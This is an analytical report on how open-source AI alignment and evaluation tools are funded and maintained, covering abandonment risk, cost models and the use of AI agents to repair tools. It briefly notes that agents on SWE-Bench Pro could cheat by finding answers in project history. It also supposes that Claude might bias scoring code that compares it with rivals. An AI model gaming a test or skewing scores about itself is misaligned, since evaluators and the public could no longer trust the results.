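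SAELens was once in Bloom's personal GitHub account but has moved to Decode's, so others can manage it without him. Neuronpedia's code was still in Lin's personal account in April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Other people may have permission to change the code, but they could not transfer the official repository if Lin became unavailable. Moving it to Decode's account would take almost no work.

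### When a tool needs computers as well as people

If TransformerLens ran out of money, researchers could keep using the version they have, but Neuronpedia's live experiments would stop as soon as nobody paid for the servers. Lin's 2024 budget was for a site that mostly ran GPT-2, which is small enough for ordinary processors. The site now offers models such as Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which need expensive graphics chips, so donors have to pay more as the site becomes more useful.

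*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduces a Neuronpedia service that translates a model's activations into English. Neuronpedia rations the computing by limiting each user to 120 requests an hour by default, and researchers who need more have to email the team.

Lin has made the site much easier to replace than Neptune or Perspective API. In March 2025 he published its code under an open-source licence, along with more than four terabytes of data. The team paused work on most new features for about two months to prepare the release. Anyone can now run a copy of Neuronpedia with their own models and data. If the official site closed, researchers would still have the published features and explanations. To experiment on large models, though, they would need their own graphics chips, and the small groups that gain most from a free service are the least likely to have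 them.

Neuronpedia has also become less dependent on other people's software. In January 2026, it was running several models on NNsight, a library from another academic project. By the end of August, the team had built its own engine for all of this work. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that, on one large model, the engine processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library, which allows higher limits for users. While comparing their engine's results with those of other engines, the team found errors in the other engines and helped to fix them.

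But the small team must now keep the engine working with every new kind of model. Lin expects to do so because Neuronpedia relies on the engine. The project is active, with a new collaboration announced in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* on 15 October 2026.

### The Evaluation Harness and its backlog

The Language Model Evaluation Harness runs standard tests on language models. A researcher picks a model and a set of tests, and the program gives the model the questions in a fixed format and calculates the scores, so laboratories can compare results.

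EleutherAI, then a new group of volunteers who had met online, created the lm-eval repository in August 2020. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*, hundreds of papers have used the software, dozens of organisations, including Nvidia and Cohere, use it internally, and it powers Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

Users of the harness can't easily find out who pays for it or how much it depends on any one person. Ecosyste.ms lists a file of code owners, the people responsible for reviewing changes, but no file that explains how the project makes decisions and none that asks for funding. An old count gives 872 commits by 59 people, an average of about 15 each, but two people could have made most of the commits. A company that relied on the harness could look up the code owners, but it couldn't tell from these counts whose departure would do the most damage or when maintenance funding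 ends.

In January 2026, EleutherAI's harness had 534 open issues and 168 open pull requests. Meyer and his contributors cleared about 30 pull requests in a month on TransformerLens. At that pace, EleutherAI's 168 would take more than five months to clear, even if nobody added any. The backlog is partly a result of the harness's popularity, and the project was still receiving updates that month. Even so, a researcher who submits a correction to a test may wait a long time for a review, and other laboratories will keep using the uncorrected test in the meantime.

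Stanford University's HELM, another framework for testing language models, is a good example of how to admit such a shortage. Its maintainers say in their *Maintenance Mode Policy* that they no longer have time to actively support research collaborations. They will publish new versions only as needed, and they list alternatives for anyone who needs more help. They also ask anyone planning a public fork to contact them first. This notice helps users decide whether to keep using the tool, whereas a growing queue gives them little idea of what to expect.

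### A few donors pay for many tools

A small team can lose a maintainer without an announcement. A grant may lapse, as Lin's did, or a student may graduate and take a job that leaves no time for the tool. AI developers can also hire maintainers away, as when Gymnasium's technical lead joined Meta. People who move on sometimes stay involved. Two years after steering Neuronpedia towards research, Bloom suggested a feature that the team added in May 2026.

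These tools also share people and donors, so one person's decision can affect several of them. Bloom maintained TransformerLens, helped found Decode and was the first author of SAELens. Nanda paid for work on TransformerLens and Inspect Evals, while Hobbhahn supported Inspect Evals and Duong. If these two donors turned to other causes in the same year, several tools would lose the people most willing to pay for work between grants.

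Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. This funding is less diverse than it looks, because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's own money in 2022, according to Long-Term Future Fund (2023). In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, which was about a month of its recent spending. It had already raised its standards because less money was available, and it estimated that the new standards would have ruled out 28% of its 2022 grants. A maintainer could therefore have lost a renewal even if their work had not changed.

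The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers wanted to do other work and that some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals, created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

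The successor, run by EA Funds, may be a poor fit for maintenance. EA Funds plans to support mainly early-stage projects, typically with less than $150,000. An established organisation can apply if it has a new project, so a maintainer may find it easier to get money for a new feature than for two years of bug fixes. Rust's funding team found that companies also prefer to fund new work over maintenance.

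Money may soon be less scarce. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. The Long-Term Future Fund passed most of its applications to Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Either sum would far exceed the cost of these tools, but someone still has to apply for the money, and a donor has to choose maintenance over a new organisation.

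### What small teams do well

These teams cost very little for what they deliver. Nanda's two-month grant for TransformerLens was $13,000, and according to the application, keeping Meyer on the project for the rest of 2025 would cost an estimated $30,000. Testing changes to PyTorch costs more than that in a day. Low costs also make a rescue possible, since one donor can keep a small tool going without persuading a company's board or a government department. But costs are low partly because some of the work is unpaid, and a replacement for Lin or Duong might reasonably expect a normal salary.

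Small teams can also build public equivalents of tools that companies keep private. Anthropic had Garcon, but outsiders had nothing comparable until Nanda wrote TransformerLens. Neuronpedia publishes material on models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba, and has no model of its own to promote. But it still depends partly on AI developers. Seven of the nine releases featured on its home page come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic is also a donor. If the companies stopped sharing their research, Neuronpedia would have much less new material.

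Many of the developers use what they build. Chanin trains sparse autoencoders and publishes them on Neuronpedia, so he is likely to run into faults in SAELens before most of his users do. Meyer and Larson, however, came to TransformerLens as software engineers. Meyer saw this as a gap in his knowledge and spoke to about a dozen users in his first weeks. They often complained that the library didn't support the models they wanted to study, a problem that version 3.0 was later designed to fix.

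## What would it cost alignment research to lose a shared tool?

If TransformerLens lost its last maintainer, the library would still work at first. Problems would come later, when something it depends on changes, and some users would never have any. For *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers whose projects had relied on abandoned packages. Few described a concrete fault. They talked more about the time they had spent on a replacement, or about problems they feared but had not yet had. In seven of the 32 interviews, developers mentioned a package whose abandonment had made no real difference, including one that a business had relied on for years.

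Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, asked 22 open-source maintainers when the abandonment of a package matters. It depends on how deeply a project has built the package into its own code, how much it needs what the package does, whether a good alternative exists, and whether outside changes will force somebody to act. Evaluation tools are vulnerable to outside changes because AI companies keep retiring models and changing their interfaces. A framework that nobody updated might soon be unable to test the newest models, which evaluators most need to test.

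### How users respond to an abandoned package

*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, measured how users respond when developers abandon a package. The study began with 28,100 packages from npm, the main index of JavaScript code, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. It counted a package as abandoned if its developers had said so publicly, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. By this definition, developers abandoned 4,108 packages, or 15%, within six years.

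The researchers then took a random sample of 60,000 public projects that might have used one of these packages. Of these, 2,288 were still in development and relied on a package when its maintenance ended. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed it, after 13.5 months on average. A larger share of comparable projects, 44%, installed a security fix. Some projects became inactive soon after the package lost maintenance and had little time to respond, so the 18% underestimates the removal rate among projects that stayed active.

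Users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package in any given period if its developers had posted a notice that they had stopped maintaining it. Developers who post a notice may also be more likely to have a successor to recommend, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a notice like HELM's takes a few minutes to write.

About half of the affected projects had no stars on GitHub, so many were probably hobby projects. A safety institute should react faster than their owners did, but if it took even a year, it would spend that year publishing results from a tool nobody was checking.

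### What users pay for

The work needed to move to another tool varies enormously. One developer Miller and colleagues interviewed had to change little more than the name under which the program loaded the package. Another expected to rewrite "huge portions of the project". If METR lost Inspect, it would be closer to the second case, because it built its own platform on top of Inspect.

Users who stay with the old tool have to repair it, and without a maintainer they each repair it separately. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one such repair. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether AI agents can fix faults in real software projects. The agents could search a project's recorded history or go to GitHub, where they might find the answer. The Center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. It sent its fixes to the shared version and published its own patched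 copy. If nobody had accepted the fixes, other laboratories would have had to find the flaw themselves.

Separate repairs also make scores hard to compare. Results from the patched copy and the original are both called SWE-Bench Pro scores, but an agent could cheat on one in ways that it couldn't on the other. A reader who sees one model at 60% and another at 55% would need to know which copy each laboratory used.

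Security faults are a rarer consequence. None of the 33 developers had suffered a security incident because of an abandoned package, though several worried about one. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes the worst kind of case, in which a malicious developer took over the npm package event-stream in 2018 without the previous maintainer realising and added code that stole cryptocurrency. Evaluators' computers may hold access keys to unreleased AI models, so attackers could have a reason to take over a neglected alignment tool too.

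Lost expertise is harder to notice, because someone may start committing code again without knowing why the old code was written as it was. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examines 750 scientific software projects that had resumed activity after going quiet. About 28% made a lasting recovery. Another 32% recovered and then declined again, and 11.5% had never revived, since the new activity came from automated accounts or a single burst of work. Outcomes were associated with how long the project had been silent and whether earlier contributors came back. The researchers favoured popular projects in choosing their sample, so the figures may not hold for obscure ones.

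### Wrong results that nobody notices

A Hugging Face update visibly broke some of the tests in Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact also warned about silent changes, which are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed.

Suppose a model can solve 30 of the 100 hacking tasks in a test. Then an update breaks the tool the model uses to type commands, but only in a fifth of the tasks. If the broken tasks are typical, the model now solves 24. An evaluator who requires extra safeguards at 25 would let the model through without them, and the final score would show no sign of the fault. Gym's `done` signal also caused errors in learning programs for years without any obvious sign.

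A broken tool makes a model look less capable than it is, while the leaked history in SWE-Bench Pro could make a model look more capable. On a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the model is worse, because a low score looks like good news and gives people less reason to check.

Maintainers catch such faults mainly by reading logs. According to Abbas and colleagues, the maintainers of Inspect Evals checked that a person or a strong model could complete the tasks, so that a faulty tool wouldn't lower the scores. They also had to repeat their manual tests whenever somebody updated an evaluation's code. A team short of money may drop these checks well before anyone would call the tool abandoned.

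### Putting a price on the risk

Miller and colleagues express the expected cost of abandonment as the chance that it will affect a project, multiplied by the effort of reacting. For a tool that many organisations share, the formula can be written out as:

expected yearly loss = p × (M + R + D)

Here p is the chance that the tool's maintainers abandon it in a given year. M is what all its users would spend in total to switch to another tool, R is the cost of rework (mostly private repairs), and D is the value of the research time they would lose to delay.

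Nobody has measured p for alignment tools. If developers abandoned npm packages at a steady rate, 15% in six years would be about 2.7% a year. That estimate is low because the researchers deliberately counted only clear cases. The rate is much higher for new software. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the libraries in Maven, an index of Java code, do not survive beyond the year of their creation. Estimates also depend heavily on how abandonment is defined. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that the number of "abandoned" scientific projects in one collection fell from 18,030 to 8,010 when they required 36 months of inactivity instead of one.

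The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose 20 organisations share a collection like Inspect Evals, and an engineer costs £120,000 a year, which is the rate implied by Arcadia's budget of about £90,000 for three people over three months. After the maintainers leave, each organisation

- spends a quarter of an engineer on private repairs for a year, a little less than users in the npm study took to leave (R = £600,000 in total);
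- then spends one month of an engineer's time on moving to something else (M = £200,000);
- loses two months of a researcher's time to waiting, at the same rate (D = £400,000).

Losing the tool would cost £1.2 million in total. At a 10% yearly chance of abandonment, the expected loss is £120,000 a year. At 3% it is £36,000, and at 25% it is £300,000.

On these figures, halving the risk of abandonment from 10% to 5% would be worth £60,000 a year, about half the cost of an engineer. Giving a second person the right to publish new versions might achieve part of that reduction in an afternoon.

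The formula leaves out the cost of wrong results. The damage from a dangerous model that passed a faulty test is hard to price, but it could easily outweigh everything else. If abandonment created a 5% chance of a £10 million error, the expected total would rise by £500,000.

### One paid team or many private repairs

The calculation is different for a sponsor deciding whether to renew a maintainer's contract, because the tool may be almost certain to be abandoned without the money. At Arcadia's rate, a team of three costs £360,000 a year. If all 20 organisations would otherwise each use a quarter of an engineer's time, they would need five engineers in total, at £600,000 a year, which is £240,000 more than the shared team.

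The break-even point is 12 organisations, because 12 quarters make three engineers. Salaries don't affect it as long as everybody pays the same rate. Other assumptions do:

| Change to the assumptions | Organisations needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Each would spend half an engineer on private repairs | 6 |
| Each would spend a tenth of an engineer | 30 |
| The shared team prevents only half of the private repairs | 24 |
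| Private engineers cost 50% more than the shared team's | 8 |

A laboratory that uses only five of the 120 tests may need less than a quarter of an engineer. If 20 organisations each needed a tenth, they would save money by letting the shared team go. The fourth row is also realistic, since some users ran their own quality checks on Inspect Evals while Arcadia was paid to maintain it. If 20 organisations each needed a quarter of an engineer, the team would have to prevent 60% of their private repairs to cover its cost.

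So a shared team saves labour only under some assumptions. The stronger reason to pay for one is that its users can compare their results and someone is looking for silent errors.

Even where a shared team is clearly cheaper, the organisations may not fund one. If all 20 split the cost evenly, each would pay £18,000 a year instead of £30,000, but any one of them would save more if the other 19 paid. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem, known as the volunteer's dilemma, with a smaller example. Five developers each need a day to move away from an abandoned package. If one of them spends two days and writes a guide, the other four need only half a day each, and the total falls from five days to four. But the person who writes the guide spends an extra day, and few of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed had done anything similar.

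### Have AI agents made abandonment cheap to repair?

AI agents could change these numbers, because much of M and R is the cost of engineers writing code. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5, in an early test, had made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed over two months. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described software migrations that its engineers would otherwise have found infeasible. The new models cost $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that they read and $40 per million that they write, so a repair that read five million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $48. Checking the repair by running the evaluation could easily cost more.

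Agents can also replace some lost expertise. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, for which researchers at Berkeley deleted the code behind the main contribution of 48 computer science papers. The agents had five hours to write something better without internet access, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases. But the rest of each project was intact, and the researchers could compare the agents' code with the code they had deleted. Someone who revives an old evaluation may have neither an intact project nor a standard for judging the new code.

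Maintainers have to check more than whether a change works. The coding company Cognition built a test around this, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) first described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. For the current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. An agent that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the remaining criteria.

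In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Among other things, the test checks whether an agent that is told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. This matters a lot in an evaluation, where the bug left behind may produce a plausible number.

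Many human contributors would probably lose marks on these tasks too, so the scores don't show that agents are only half as good as human maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers found subtle problems in that change. Agents might also do better in ordinary use, where a maintainer can send a change back. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests in an older benchmark, but pointed out that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to comments.

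This evidence suggests that writing the repair is now a small part of the cost for many tools. If agents cut each organisation's private repairs to a twentieth of an engineer's time while the shared team still needed three people, the break-even point would rise from 12 organisations to 60. The real figure should be lower, because the shared team can use agents too. Still, saving programmers' time is a weaker reason to fund a shared maintainer than it was in 2025.

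### What the agents leave undone

When agents can repair a tool with little effort, it is easier for every laboratory to have its own version. Suppose each repair has a 5% chance of introducing an error that nobody notices. If 20 laboratories have their agents repair the tool separately, the chance that at least one of them gets wrong results is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With one shared repair the chance is only 5%, but an error affects all 20, so on average one laboratory is wrong in either case. Laboratories with separate versions may notice an error when their results disagree, whereas a shared version can be corrected for everyone at once. A shared version also lets readers assume that two scores came from the same test, which they can't do when laboratories repair the tool separately, even if every repair is good.

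Somebody also has to choose the official repair, which is difficult if the tool's owner has disappeared. The Python Package Index has a procedure for taking over an abandoned package name, but according to Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, this routinely takes longer than making a fork with a new name. The same list includes the project in which a bot makes every commit, so it looks active and users assume a person is in charge.

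Review still depends on people whom users trust. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, told IT Brew that AI has brought him many more bug reports (*The challenge of continuity in open-source development*, 2026). He said he feels responsible for his public work because it has his name on it. An agent has no such reputation to lose. If agents write more changes and reports while the number of trusted reviewers stays the same, the review queue gets longer.

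Agents may even reduce the supply of reviewers. LeadDev summarises an economic model by Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in which people who let AI write their code stop reading a tool's documentation, asking questions in public and sending fixes. Maintainers then get less of the attention that brings them a reputation and paid work. The model describes ordinary open-source businesses, whereas alignment tools depend more on grants. But donors also look for evidence that people use a tool, and future maintainers often start by asking a question or fixing a small bug.

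An agent also can't pay for Neuronpedia's graphics chips, or repair a hosted service whose owner never released the model behind it.

Another difficulty for alignment research is that the models best at repairing tools come from the companies being tested. If Claude rewrites the scoring code of an evaluation that compares Claude with GPT-6, readers may doubt the result even if the code is perfect. Claude could bias the scores without cheating if it were better at detecting when the scorer is unfair to answers written in its own style. An evaluator can have a competitor's model review the change, and should have a person with no stake in the result approve it. A model with public weights would let others repeat the repair exactly, but the two Chinese models of this kind in Cognition's comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, scored only 19.3% and 17.7%.

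### When losing a tool does no harm

Many tools end because people no longer need them. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey in which developers' two most common reasons for archiving a project were that alternatives had overtaken it and that it had evolved into a successor. Apollo Research was better off with Inspect than with its own framework, and Chainer's users could move to PyTorch.

Maintaining a superseded tool also has drawbacks. Its engineers could be working on the replacement, and researchers may split between the old tool and the new one and get results that don't match. Retiring a test can also be useful if every new model gets nearly full marks or if the test never measured what it was named for, because a sponsor's money for another year of repairs would mostly keep people using it out of habit.

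How much harm the loss does depends a good deal on timing. If the old tool and its replacement both work for a few months, researchers can run the same models through both and learn how the scores relate, so they can still use ten years of old results with some loss of precision. If the old tool stops working before the new one is ready, nobody can make that comparison, however good the replacement is.
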